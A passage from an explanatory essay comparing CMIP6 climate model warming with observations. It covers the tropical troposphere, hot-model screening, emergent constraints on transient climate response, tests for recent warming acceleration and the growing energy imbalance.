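The team also found an error in the models' inputs. The data on smoke from fires became much more variable partway through the period. In one model, this change alone added 0.04°C per decade of spurious warming. All CMIP6 models use the same smoke data, but the size of the effect probably differs between them.

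| | °C per decade, 1979–2014 |
|---|---|
| Average CMIP6 model | 0.30 |
| Smoke error, if the other models share it | −0.04 |
| Internal variability | −0.07 |
| Adjusted model average | 0.19 |
| Satellite range | 0.10 to 0.20 |

The adjusted average is at the top of the satellite range. The two adjustments account for about three-quarters of the gap between the models and a middle satellite value of 0.15°C per decade, leaving 0.04°C. They account for only a little over half of the gap with the lowest satellite trend, leaving 0.09°C. The paper's conclusion that variability and forcing "largely explain" the difference is reasonable for the middle and upper end of the range but too strong for the lower end. The uncertainty in the variability estimate is as large as the estimate itself, so variability could contribute anywhere from zero to 0.14°C per decade.

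The earlier explanation in Santer's 2017 paper, that the models' inputs were wrong, has not held up as well. Modellers tried to correct CMIP5's volcanic and solar inputs for CMIP6, but Santer and colleagues found in 2021 that the average trend for 2001–2019 was virtually the same in both generations. This doesn't refute the explanation, because other inputs and the models themselves also changed.

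### Is the cool Pacific really chance?

The 2022 estimate depends on the models being right about the Pacific. The statistical method was trained on models in which greenhouse gases usually warm the eastern Pacific strongly, so when observations showed little warming there, it tended to attribute the difference to chance. If greenhouse gases actually help to keep the eastern Pacific cool, the method misclassified a model error as chance. Po-Chedley and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their results depend on how reliable the models are.

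*Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* reports that most model runs warmed the eastern tropical Pacific too much over 1970–2022, but that a few matched the observations. The observed pattern is therefore unusual in the models, but possible. Zhuo (2025), however, cites recent research that finds the mismatch is probably due in part to systematic model errors rather than to chance alone.

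A different statistical method supports Zhuo. *Observed fingerprint of global warming exposes model biases in regional climate attribution* estimated the forced pattern by comparing observed temperatures at each place with the models' global average, so it didn't rely on the models for the regional pattern. The estimated pattern showed weak warming in the eastern Pacific and cooling in the Southern Ocean, which the models failed to reproduce. But a slow natural swing that coincided with global warming would also show up in this pattern, so the method can make the opposite mistake and attribute natural variability to forcing.

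Both chance and model error probably contributed. A model error in the Pacific would affect projections of future warming, because where the ocean warms influences how much heat the planet loses to space. But it would be a different error from the one McKitrick and Christy infer.

### From too much warming to too much sensitivity

McKitrick and Christy argue that the models would need a lower equilibrium sensitivity to match the observations. More sensitive models tend to warm the troposphere more. Across their 38 models the correlation is 0.60, so differences in sensitivity account for about 36% of the variation in warming. The rest comes from other factors, such as aerosols, ocean heat uptake and chance.

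A correlation of that size is too weak to determine the right sensitivity very precisely. Po-Chedley said in *Natural variations help resolve a climate puzzle* (2021) that both high-sensitivity and low-sensitivity models can match the satellites, and that sensitivity is "not the sole determinant of atmospheric warming". If chance also reduced the observed trend, estimating sensitivity directly from that trend would give too low a value.

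Spencer thinks the physical explanation is that the models' water vapour feedback is too strong. In this feedback, warming adds vapour, which traps more heat and causes more warming. In support, he notes that the models with the strongest hotspots tend to have the strongest vapour feedback. But a warm upper troposphere also radiates more heat to space, which reduces warming. A model with a strong hotspot has more of both effects, and they partly cancel. A weaker hotspot would therefore lower the models' sensitivity by much less than the change in vapour feedback alone would.

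The vapour measurements show at least as much moistening per degree of warming as the models do, so they don't support Spencer's view either. They aren't decisive, because most vapour is in the lower atmosphere and his doubts are mainly about the drier air above.

Much of the models' excess warming aloft probably starts at the surface. Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues note that the tropical sea surface has also warmed less than in the average model. With an amplification of 1.6, a model that warms the sea by 0.05°C per decade too much will warm the air above it by 0.08°C too much, even if it simulates storms perfectly. Critics therefore shouldn't count the two mismatches as independent evidence, because they are largely the same error.

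A smaller error seems to arise in the air itself. *A potential explanation for the global increase in tropical cyclone rapid intensification* cites work by Keil and colleagues, who found that models on average warm the upper troposphere too much for a given warming lower down. Better simulation of storms might fix this part of the gap.

The most sensitive models also raise the average. RealClimate (2023) plotted tropical trends for all the models and for those whose transient climate response (TCR) is within the IPCC's likely range. Its January 2026 update reports that sea surface trends in the second group "line up very nicely" with observations worldwide. Po-Chedley reported in a 2024 talk that, in the tropical troposphere, models with a sensitivity of about 3°C, the IPCC's best estimate, largely agreed with the satellites once he had also allowed for variability and the smoke error. The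 tropical data therefore give good reason to doubt the most sensitive models but little reason to lower the IPCC's best estimate.

The two sides agree more about the causes than their public arguments suggest. Christy co-wrote the 2023 assessment with Po-Chedley and scientists from STAR and RSS. They agreed that errors in the models' forcing and in their response to greenhouse gases both probably contribute to the gap between modeled and observed warming, that internal variability has reduced the observed warming, and that the observations may be biased. The two sides still disagree about how much each factor matters.

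### The US Energy Department's review

The tropical comparison became part of a political dispute in July 2025, when the US Energy Department published the review by Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, McKitrick and Spencer. It presented the models' excess warming in the troposphere as evidence that they are unreliable guides to policy. Three of the five were assessing their own work, since Christy and Spencer produce the UAH record and McKitrick and Christy wrote the 2020 paper. That doesn't make them wrong, and Schmidt was in a similar position when he helped to score NASA's old projections. But the review had no authors from the groups that had reached different conclusions.

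The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, a reply of over 400 pages by more than 85 researchers, published in September 2025. The researchers accused the DOE group's five members of citing the literature selectively and misrepresenting it, and concluded that the group's report was not fit to inform policy. The five had a stronger case on the tropical troposphere than on most other subjects, because the mismatch between models and observations is real and mainstream scientists had documented it.

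The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own report the same month. They examined the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, and concluded that it was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether models warm the tropical air too fast, which is a much narrower question. Even UAH's record shows the global lower atmosphere warming by 0.16°C per decade up to December 2025 (*Global Temperature Report*, 2026).

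The Energy Department disbanded the group in September 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set the group up. The EPA repealed the 2009 finding in February, but it based the repeal mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act, not on the five researchers' criticisms of climate models.

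## Models that warm too fast and whether to exclude them

The most sensitive CMIP6 models raise the multi-model average for warming at the surface as well as in the tropical air. Researchers disagree about whether to include these models in the average, and the choice affects both projections of future warming and how well the average matches past warming.

### Why sensitivity rose

To estimate a model's equilibrium sensitivity, modellers quadruple carbon dioxide in a single step, run the model for 150 years, extrapolate to the warming at which the energy budget would balance again, and halve it. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) reports estimates made this way for the 27 CMIP6 models then available. Sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP5, and the average rose from 3.3 to 3.9°C. Nine of the new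 models were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model.

Most of the increase came from low clouds outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean. Clouds outside the tropics supplied about 0.1°C of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide in CMIP5 and about 0.4°C in CMIP6. Cloud water can stay liquid well below freezing, so cold clouds are often a mixture of ice and droplets. When such a cloud warms, droplets replace some of the ice. The droplets reflect more sunlight and make the cloud last longer, which limits the warming. Clouds in CMIP6 models start with less ice to replace, so this effect is weaker. Zelinka and colleagues call this explanation plausible but not established.

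In at least some models, the extra liquid brought the clouds closer to observations but made the temperature trend worse. Zelinka and colleagues raised two possible explanations. The real climate may be very sensitive, or the older models may have had two errors that cancelled, and modellers have fixed only one of them. They also noted that the Southern Ocean absorbs heat so efficiently that extra warming there takes a long time to show, which means a model can have a high equilibrium sensitivity and still match the record so far.

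### Why the average is not a forecast

Centres contribute climate models if they have the money and staff, and some contribute several. The models are therefore not a random sample of all the reasonable ways to build one, so averaging them is different from averaging dozens of measurements. The 27 models in the cloud study came from 19 centres. When Zelinka and colleagues counted each centre once, the rise in average sensitivity was not statistically significant.

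Related models can shift the average noticeably. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) lists how much 31 CMIP6 models warmed between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024. The two that warmed most, HadGEM3 and UKESM1, both come from Britain's Met Office, and the second is built on the first. Excluding them lowers the average warming from 0.93°C to 0.89°C. If three more centres had borrowed the same code, the average would probably have risen further without any new evidence about the climate.

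Earlier IPCC reports mostly weighted every model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) explains that this gave reasonable results largely because the models' climate sensitivities happened to cover about the same range as the other evidence. The ranges differ in CMIP6, where about 18% of the models have a sensitivity above 5°C, while the other evidence suggests roughly a one-in-twenty chance that the true value is that high.

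### Three generations against the record

Hausfather's December 2025 comparison in Skeptical Science covers CMIP3, CMIP5, CMIP6 and a subset of CMIP6 that excludes the most and least sensitive models. For the models and several temperature records, he calculated the trend to 2025 from every start year between 1970 and 2011. He then plotted the observed trends against the range that covers 90% of the models. The plot shows how much the result depends on the start year.

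| Models | Trend since 1970 | Trends that start later |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | About right | Too slow; observations leave the range for starts in 2002–2004 |
| CMIP5 | About 10% too fast | Too slow after about 2000; observations are above the range over the past 18 years |
| CMIP6, all models | 23 to 25% too fast | About right in the mid-2000s, slightly slow since |
| CMIP6, screened | Similar to CMIP5 | Somewhat slow, but observations stay inside the range |

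So the generation of models that best fits the last 20 years does so even though it has the worst fit over the last 55. Hausfather thinks it is too early to say whether the hot models were right. If human-caused warming is now about 0.27°C per decade, as he and others estimated in 2025, the screened models are closer to that rate than the full set is.

The display removes the temptation to pick a start year, but every trend in it ends in the same few hot years. If chance had made the last three years 0.15°C warmer, the warming rate per decade would rise by only 0.01°C for a 56-year trend, but by 0.04°C for a 24-year trend and 0.10°C for a 15-year trend. The short trends on the right of the display are therefore much weaker evidence than the long ones on the left. The start years also aren't separate tests, because a trend from 2002 and one from 2004 share nearly all their data.

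*Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) presents trends from one start year, 1979. Spencer ranked 34 CMIP6 models by surface trend and placed the average of four observational records among them. Two of the records show the same warming, 0.205°C per decade. The observations had moved up one place since his previous ranking, mainly because 2024 was very warm.

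Spencer runs a satellite record, so his start year is a natural choice, but it falls in the period where Hausfather's display shows CMIP6 matching observations worst. For starts between 1970 and the early 1990s, the observed trends are near the bottom of the models' range. The two comparisons therefore don't conflict, but a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, and it counts closely related models separately. Most of Spencer's records also use water temperatures at sea, so a like-for-like comparison would probably move the observations up a little.

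### Reading sensitivity off past warming

Researchers can use the disagreement among models to narrow the range of a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as TCR. In a method called an emergent constraint, they start from a relation across models between that quantity and a measurable one, such as past warming. They then use the observed value of the measurable quantity to narrow the range of the other.

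Boardman and colleagues used warming since 1975 because greenhouse gases have dominated the change in forcing since then. They averaged 11 years at each end to reduce the effect of weather. A model that responds more strongly to forcing should have warmed more, which is also the physical reasoning behind the implied TCR. The table uses six of their 31 models to show how well this works, and its last column comes from a straight line fitted to all 31.

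| Model | Warming, 1975–85 to 2014–24 (°C) | Actual TCR (°C) | TCR from the line (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIROC6 | 0.54 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| NorESM2-MM | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| CNRM-CM6-1-HR | 0.84 | 2.48 | 1.84 |
| CESM2 | 0.97 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| CanESM5 | 1.24 | 2.74 | 2.43 |
| UKESM1 | 1.44 | 2.79 | 2.72 |

The least-squares line is

TCR = 0.61 + 1.46 × warming

Boardman and colleagues' result implies that the real world warmed by about 0.82°C between the same two periods. Putting that into the equation gives a TCR of 0.61 + 1.46 × 0.82, or 1.81°C. The 31 models average 1.97°C, so the constraint lowers the estimate by 0.16°C.

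The uncertainty comes mostly from the models' scatter around the line, which has a standard deviation of 0.30°C. With 31 models, that gives a 90% range of about 1.3 to 2.3°C, close to the 1.28 to 2.33°C that Boardman and colleagues published. When they multiplied their estimate of natural variability by 2.7, their range widened only to 1.18 to 2.42°C. Leaving out the years after 2019 lowers their central estimate only slightly.

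In theory the line should pass through zero, because a model that doesn't respond to forcing shouldn't warm. Each model's own weather adds noise to its warming, which flattens the fitted line. Constraining the line to pass through zero would give a TCR of 1.71°C, so the choice makes little difference here.

The scatter is a greater limitation, because past warming explains only a little over half of the variation in TCR between models. NorESM2-MM and CNRM-CM6-1-HR, for example, both warmed almost exactly as much as the real world, yet one has nearly twice the TCR of the other. The choice of temperature record also matters. *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2*, a comparison of simple climate models, found that projections constrained with HadCRUT5 were noticeably warmer than those constrained with the older HadCRUT4.

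### What the IPCC did with the hot models

The IPCC's sixth report narrowed the likely range of TCR from 1.0–2.5°C in the fifth report to 1.4–2.2°C. It combined emergent constraints with other evidence, including the physics of feedbacks and the energy budget since the 1800s. It showed the CMIP6 models' own sensitivities only for comparison and did not use them directly as evidence.

The IPCC also stopped using the raw model average for its main temperature projections. Instead, it averaged the ranges from three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 results to fit past warming. It then averaged those combined ranges with the output of an emulator, a simple climate model set to match the assessed climate sensitivity. The table gives warming from 1850–1900 to 2081–2100, with 90% ranges, for four scenarios from low to very high emissions.

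| Scenario | Raw CMIP6 (°C) | IPCC's assessed warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
| SSP3-7.0 | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) |

The best estimates fell by 0.2 to 0.4°C and the upper limits by up to 0.9°C.

The IPCC's assessed figures for global temperature and sea level correct for models that warm too fast, but a researcher who wants to project rainfall in one region, or the hottest day of the year, still needs the models themselves. In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and four colleagues therefore proposed using only models with a transient climate response (TCR) between 1.4 and 2.2°C to project likely outcomes. According to Carbon Brief, this screen closely reproduces the IPCC's assessed warming and drops about 40% of the models.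 Screening on equilibrium sensitivity instead would drop 60%. They suggested keeping the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

### Is the screened match a success?

The screened models reproduce the warming since 1970 well, and RealClimate plots them beside the full set. This match can't count as an independent success, because observed warming since the 1970s helped to set the TCR range. A screen based on that range tends to remove models that disagree with the same warming.

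The circle isn't complete, however, because the screen uses TCR and not the fit to the record. In Boardman and colleagues' list it would keep 21 of the 31 models. It would drop both NorESM2-MM and CNRM-CM6-1-HR, which match the observed warming almost perfectly, and keep MIROC6 and CAMS-CSM1-0, which warmed about a third too little. The average warming would fall from 0.93 to 0.86°C, cutting the excess over observations from about 13% to 5%. (Hausfather's excess is larger because he used different years and a different set of models.)

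Defenders of screening can also reply that the TCR range rests on more than recent warming. Carbon Brief notes that the very sensitive models simulated historical temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it. Screening is meant to improve projections, and using old data for that is sound as long as nobody then counts the same data as a test.

A fair test needs data that wasn't used to fit the method. One option is to treat each model in turn as the real world and predict its future warming from its past warming and the other models. Liang, Gillett and Monahan did this in *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming*. Projections constrained by past warming came closer to the withheld model's future than unconstrained ones did, and under high emissions about 90% of the withheld results fell within the 90% ranges.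 This is good evidence that past warming helps predict future warming, at least among the models.

The other option is to wait for more observations. The constraint studies behind the IPCC's range used temperatures up to 2019 at the latest, so only later temperatures are new data. These have stayed within the screened models' range, but six years is far too short to show whether the screening works.

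Researchers can weight models instead of applying a hard cut-off, which gives full weight to a model with a TCR of 2.19°C and none to one with a TCR of 2.21°C. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) weights 37 CMIP6 models by how well they match observed temperatures. Its projections show somewhat more warming than some current methods, with less uncertainty, and did well in tests on data held back from the fitting. But the analysis covers only 2016 to 2024. Short-term variability has a large effect on global temperature over nine years, and these nine end with two record years, so the narrower range deserves some suspicion.

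### An error that all the models share

Leaving out one model at a time can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the left-out model, which stands in for the real world, has it too. Pendergrass, Koven and colleagues warn that a strong relation across models can come from a shared, oversimplified treatment of some process. A constraint based on such a relation looks precise but is overconfident.

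The Pacific may be such a case. In *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints*, Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues first reproduced the usual result with 59 CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. The observed warming of 0.18°C per decade over 1981–2014 implied an equilibrium sensitivity of 2.7°C and a TCR of 1.6°C. They then asked why sensitive models had warmed too much.

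Part of the answer is the pattern effect, which means that how much heat the planet loses to space depends on where the sea surface warms. In the eastern tropical Pacific, air sinks over cool water. If that water stays cool while the rest of the tropics warms, the air above becomes more stable and low clouds spread, reflecting more sunlight. The eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean cooled over these decades, but the models generally simulated warming there.

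Armour and colleagues compared eight coupled models with atmosphere-only versions that used observed sea surface temperatures. With the observed temperature pattern, even highly sensitive models lost enough heat to be consistent with the observed warming rate. So a model can warm too fast because it puts the warming in the wrong places, even if its long-term sensitivity is right. They concluded that sensitivity constraints based on recent warming are too low, and that this warming provides "very little information about climate sensitivity".

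Even with this explanation, the hot models overstated past warming, and a wrong pattern is as much a fault in the physics as a wrong sensitivity. But the explanation weakens the case for excluding them from projections, because the observed pattern may change. If the eastern Pacific begins to catch up, the planet will lose less heat per degree of warming and will warm faster.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by treating the eastern Pacific's slow warming as chance and removing its effect before applying the constraint. Under the very high SSP5-8.5 scenario, the 90% range for late-century warming rose from 3.3–5.4°C to 4.1–5.8°C. The new best estimate was very close to the raw CMIP6 average, and they concluded that the models don't warm too strongly on average. Under the low SSP1-2.6 scenario, they found that warming would probably pass 2°C, which the IPCC had thought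 unlikely.

Their result depends on the slow warming being mostly chance, and the tropical evidence doesn't settle whether it was. If greenhouse gases or Antarctic meltwater help to keep the eastern Pacific cool, it may stay cool for decades, in which case the ordinary constraint will be more accurate for this century. The IPCC judged it more likely than not that constraints from recent warming are biased low, but it had no studies that measured the bias. The upper limit of its likely range for TCR, 2.2°C, is therefore less certain than the lower limit.

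More observations will narrow estimates of TCR faster than estimates of equilibrium sensitivity. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, fed simulated observations up to 2050 into a simple climate model. This narrowed the 90% range of TCR by 65% and that of equilibrium sensitivity by 42%. When the true equilibrium sensitivity was about 5°C, the range of its estimate was still 2.9°C wide at the end of the century, because the deep ocean responds slowly.

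For a best estimate, screening or weighting models is better than taking a raw average, which depends on which centres happened to take part. The case for excluding hot models from estimates of risk is much weaker. *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, a 2022 letter to *Nature* by Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, objected to the proposal. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) defends such simulations as a way to examine what would happen if sensitivity were very high.

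### Studies that used the raw average

Many studies of climate impacts used the CMIP6 average without adjusting it. For example, *Greater Greenland Ice Sheet contribution to global sea level rise in CMIP6* compared 28 models from each of the last two generations under similar, very high forcing. By 2071–2100, the CMIP6 average was 0.6°C warmer globally than the previous generation's, and up to 2.2°C warmer in parts of the Arctic. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* describes a study of mass extinction in the oceans in which the planet warms by about 5°C by 2100 and 18°C by 2300. Lange (2022) points out in *Too Hot To Be True* that impacts appear earlier, and are larger by 2100, in simulations driven by CMIP6 than in those driven by CMIP5. Some of this difference comes only from the choice of models, so a reader comparing an old study with a new one could easily mistake it for new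 evidence of harm.

The main problem with hot models is that they reach a given level of warming too early. Their simulations of a world at 2°C may still be as good as any other model's. Hausfather and colleagues therefore recommend reporting impacts by level of warming wherever possible, which lets researchers use all the models. They recommend estimating separately when each level will be reached. The full CMIP6 average passes 1.5°C in about 2025 and the screened average in about 2030, so near-term dates from the full average may be about five years too early.

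This doesn't work for everything. Some impacts depend on how fast the warming comes, or on where aerosols are. Others have little to do with sensitivity. Projections of drought in southwestern North America differ widely between models, mostly for other reasons, so removing the hot models would discard information without making the projections more reliable.

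## Faster recent warming and the growing energy imbalance

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that warm too much, but some recent evidence suggests that models warm too little. The planet's surface has warmed faster since about 2012 than in the decades before, and satellite measurements show that the Earth's rate of heat gain has grown faster than in most models. The satellite measurements are harder to reconcile with the models than the surface warming is.

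### The first month above 2°C

November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average in ERA5, the EU's reanalysis. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, reported that no earlier month since 1940 had reached 2°C, and that the previous record was 1.77°C, in December 2023. August and October also set records for the time of year, according to Baddour (2026), in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels*. Other temperature datasets can differ from ERA5 by 0.1°C, so some may put November slightly below 2°C.

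A very strong El Niño explains much of this. In November the central tropical Pacific was about half a degree warmer than in November 2015, the previous monthly record. Hausfather estimates that the long-term trend has reached 1.48°C and that November was nearly 0.6°C above it. The peak months of earlier big El Niños were 0.35 to 0.45°C above the trend.

Scripps News' *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026) included a report that many climate models don't reach November's level of warmth for another seven or eight years. This is poor evidence that the models understate warming, because seven or eight years of warming at the present rate is only about 0.2°C, and a strong El Niño can easily add more than that. Averaging the models also removes the El Niños that each one simulates.

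The annual temperature for 2026 is also a weaker test than it looks. In May, Hausfather forecast 1.46°C for the year, with a range of 1.36 to 1.59°C, and thought a record unlikely (*Higher warming predictions for 2026 and 2027*, 2026), while Hansen expected one. In late November, the EU's climate monitor still thought 2026 would most likely come second (The New Indian Express, *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record*, 2026). By early December, 2026 was level with 2024 in ERA5, at about 1.6°C.

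Hansen's forecast has held up better than most people expected in May. But Hausfather's forecast came from a regression on the year, recent temperatures and the predicted El Niño, and didn't use climate sensitivity. The predictions he used were also for an El Niño about as strong as that of 2015–16, and the real one has been stronger. A record in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence on whether the sensitivity is 3 or 4.5°C.

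### Has warming accelerated?

To detect a change in the warming rate, researchers have to distinguish it from the natural ups and downs of a few years. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), tried to remove some of those ups and downs first. They described temperature since 1950 as

temperature = smooth trend + a × El Niño + b × volcanoes + c × sun + noise

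They drew a smooth curve through the data and used the three natural influences, each with its own delay, to fit what was left. They subtracted that fit from the data, drew a new curve through the adjusted data, and repeated the procedure until the answer stopped changing.

Two tests compare a straight line with other fits to temperatures since 1970. The first uses a parabola, and the second uses a line with a single bend. Because the year of the bend is chosen to fit the data, the second test uses simulations to find how large a bend could arise by chance.

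In the raw data up to 2024, neither test reached 95% confidence. In the adjusted data, all five temperature records passed the parabola test at over 98% confidence and the bend test at over 99%, with the bend in 2013 or 2014. Without the hot years of 2023 and 2024, only the NASA and NOAA records still passed the bend test at 95%.

*How not to detect warming acceleration* (Hausfather, 2026) repeats the bend test with data up to 2025. The p-value in the table is the chance of a bend at least this large if the underlying warming were steady.

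| Data | Who ran the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, to 2024 | Foster and Rahmstorf | Below 95% confidence |
| Raw, to 2025 | Hausfather | p = 0.06 for the average of six records; 0.02 to 0.13 for single records |
| Adjusted, to 2024 | Foster and Rahmstorf | Over 99% confidence |
| Natural influences and bend fitted together, to 2025 | Hausfather | p below 0.001 |

The case for acceleration therefore depends on the adjustment. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, found the methods generally sound but objected that the tests treat the adjusted data as if the adjustment were exact. Hausfather's last test addresses part of this objection because it estimates the natural influences and the change in the warming rate together. It doesn't address Lenssen's other point, that some natural variability remains in the adjusted data. An El Niño index captures swings of a year or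 two much better than slow changes in the Pacific.

Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, objected instead that Foster and Rahmstorf had not properly accounted for the tendency of one warm year to follow another. Failing to do so can make bends appear that aren't real. But when he applied another test to the same adjusted data, he also found a bend around 2013–14 and that the warming rate had doubled. The speed-up is probably real, though none of these tests can identify its cause.

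### Is the rate 0.40 or 0.27°C per decade?

A straight line through 2011–2025 does give warming of 0.4°C per decade, but that figure overstates the change in the warming rate. Hausfather traced the problem in a 2026 paper by Jin and Pu, which compared 0.40°C per decade for those years with 0.20°C for 1971–2025. The paper's recent line begins 0.11°C below where the line for the earlier years ends, although the climate did not suddenly cool by that much in 2011. If the two lines are required to meet, the recent one is less steep.

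Jin and Pu also tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015 and kept the one with the largest contrast. Hausfather applied this procedure to 5,000 artificial records with steady warming, and it falsely detected acceleration in 22 to 34% of them. Some researchers made the same mistakes when they claimed that warming had slowed after 1998.

| Estimate | °C per decade |
|---|---|
| Separate straight line, 2011–2025 | 0.40 |
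| Continuous line with a bend in 2010 | 0.32 |
| Continuous line with a bend in 2012 | 0.35 (0.26 to 0.45) |
| Adjusted for El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, since 2013 or 2014 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Average of screened CMIP6 models, 2013–2025 | 0.30 |
| Human-caused warming | 0.27 |

The last row comes from Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2026), in *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*, a summary of an annual update of the main climate indicators. It covers only the warming they attribute to human activities, which reached 1.37°C in 2025. The previous year's update also gave about 0.27°C per decade. Making the lines meet in 2010 removes well over half the gap between 0.40 and 0.27. The rest could be natural variability, or the human-caused rate could be somewhat higher than Forster and colleagues estimate.

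The CMIP6 row matters most for judging the models. Lenssen found that the screened models' average trend rose from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025. Warming in the models therefore sped up by nearly as much as observed warming, and the observations stay within the models' spread. Surface temperatures alone give little reason to think that models now understate warming.

### How the energy imbalance is measured

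The energy imbalance is the sunlight Earth absorbs minus the heat it radiates to space. It is the right-hand side of the energy balance equation:

N = F − λT

While N is positive, the planet keeps gaining heat. About 89% of this heat goes into the ocean, 6% into land and 4% into melting ice, and only 1% warms the air. The imbalance also shows how much warming is still to come. If forcing stayed where it is now, the surface would eventually warm by another N/λ. With N at 1.12 W/m² and λ at 1.2, that is about 0.9°C. (Holding forcing steady is not the same as ending emissions, after which carbon dioxide would slowly fall.)

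NASA's CERES satellite instruments measure the sunlight Earth reflects and the heat it emits. They detect year-to-year changes well, but their absolute error is several W/m², which is larger than the energy imbalance. Researchers therefore adjust the satellite data, within their uncertainties, so that the average imbalance for 2005–2015 matches the measured buildup of heat in the ocean over those years.

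A slow drift in the instruments could still distort the trend, and no other group has a comparable satellite record. But ocean measurements from Argo floats show much the same changes over time, which makes a large error unlikely.

Forster and colleagues report that the imbalance rose about 40%, from an average of 0.79 W/m² in 2006–18 to 1.12 W/m² in 2013–25. The two periods share six years, which hides some of the change. If both figures came from one consistent series, the average for 2019–25 would be about 0.6 W/m² higher than for 2006–12.

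### Where the models fall short

In 2025, Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues drew attention to a mismatch between Earth's observed energy imbalance and climate models. Vrouwenvelder (2025) wrote in the journal's summary of their paper that the imbalance is now almost double what the models predicted. Later work co-written by Mauritsen supports the narrower claim that the imbalance has grown about twice as fast as in the models, although its average size is close to the modelled average.

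In that later work, *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (2026), Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen examined 239 runs of 30 CMIP6 models. Many models leak or create energy, by as much as 3 or 4 W/m², so the researchers first subtracted each model's imbalance without any forcing, then compared the models with CERES observations for 2001–2025.

| Compared with the satellite data | Models consistent, out of 30 |
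|---|---|
| Average imbalance, 2001–2025 | 13 (15 too low, 2 too high) |
| Trend in the imbalance, 2001–2025 | 10 |
| Trend since 1985, using older satellite data as well | 8 |

The models' average imbalance is too high at the start of the period and too low at the end, so the two errors partly cancel when averaged over the whole period. Individual years are less of a problem, since even the record imbalance of 1.8 W/m² in 2023 is within the range of the model runs.

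Bimpiri and colleagues suspected that a technical fault had reduced the models' imbalance partway through the period. The instructions for CMIP6 scenarios called for a constant haze of volcanic particles from 2015, although no large eruption has occurred since. The researchers found signs of this problem in only five models, so it can't account for the general mismatch. In one of the five, CESM2, the trend would otherwise have been about twice as large. Another model, KACE-1-0-G, came closest to the observed trend, but probably by accident, because its imbalance suddenly jumped upward.

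### Why the planet is absorbing more sunlight

The imbalance has grown mainly because the Earth reflects less sunlight than it did in 2000. Researchers have proposed four explanations, and several may be correct.

Governments have cut sulphur pollution from power stations, factories and ships, so there is less sulphate aerosol in the air. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter, so cleaner air lets more sunlight in. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that human-caused forcing grew by 0.4 W/m² per decade in the 2000s and 0.6 in the 2010s, mostly because of this cleaner air. Bimpiri and colleagues say that aerosol cooling is declining faster in reality than in the CMIP6 models. But they also cite Park and Soden, who found in 2025 that aerosols had hardly affected the trend in the energy imbalance.

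If warming itself thins or shrinks clouds, the planet absorbs more sunlight as it warms. Climate models may underestimate this cloud feedback, in which case climate sensitivity is higher than the models' average.

Much of the eastern Pacific cooled or barely warmed from 1980 to 2005, but it has warmed more since 2006. Through the pattern effect, this warming would reduce low clouds and let in more sunlight, even if neither the forcing nor the long-term sensitivity had changed.

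Natural internal variability can shift Earth's energy imbalance by up to 0.2 W/m² in either direction for 15 years at a time. Bimpiri and colleagues point out that this variability can't explain the whole observed trend without some change in forcing.

The midpoints of 2006–18 and 2013–25 are seven years apart. At 0.6 W/m² per decade, forcing grew by 0.42 W/m² in that time. The surface warmed by about 0.19°C, which at a λ of 1.2 sends an extra 0.23 W/m² to space. By this rough calculation, the imbalance should have risen by about 0.19 W/m², but it rose by 0.33 W/m², which leaves about 0.14 W/m² to explain.

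At a higher sensitivity of 4.5°C, λ is 0.82 and the expected rise is about 0.26 W/m², which closes only roughly half of this 0.14 W/m² gap. Closing all of it would take a sensitivity of nearly 8°C, which almost nobody believes. The rest came from forcing that grew faster than estimated, from the pattern of warming, or from natural variability.

Bimpiri and colleagues reach a similar view with a different argument. A model whose only fault was low sensitivity should underestimate the imbalance throughout, rather than overestimate it in the early 2000s. They think the mismatch is more likely to come from variability or wrong forcing than from underestimated sensitivity, though they say they can't clearly separate the causes. This seems right, but a sensitivity above 3°C could still be a partial cause.

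### A higher estimate of the transient climate response

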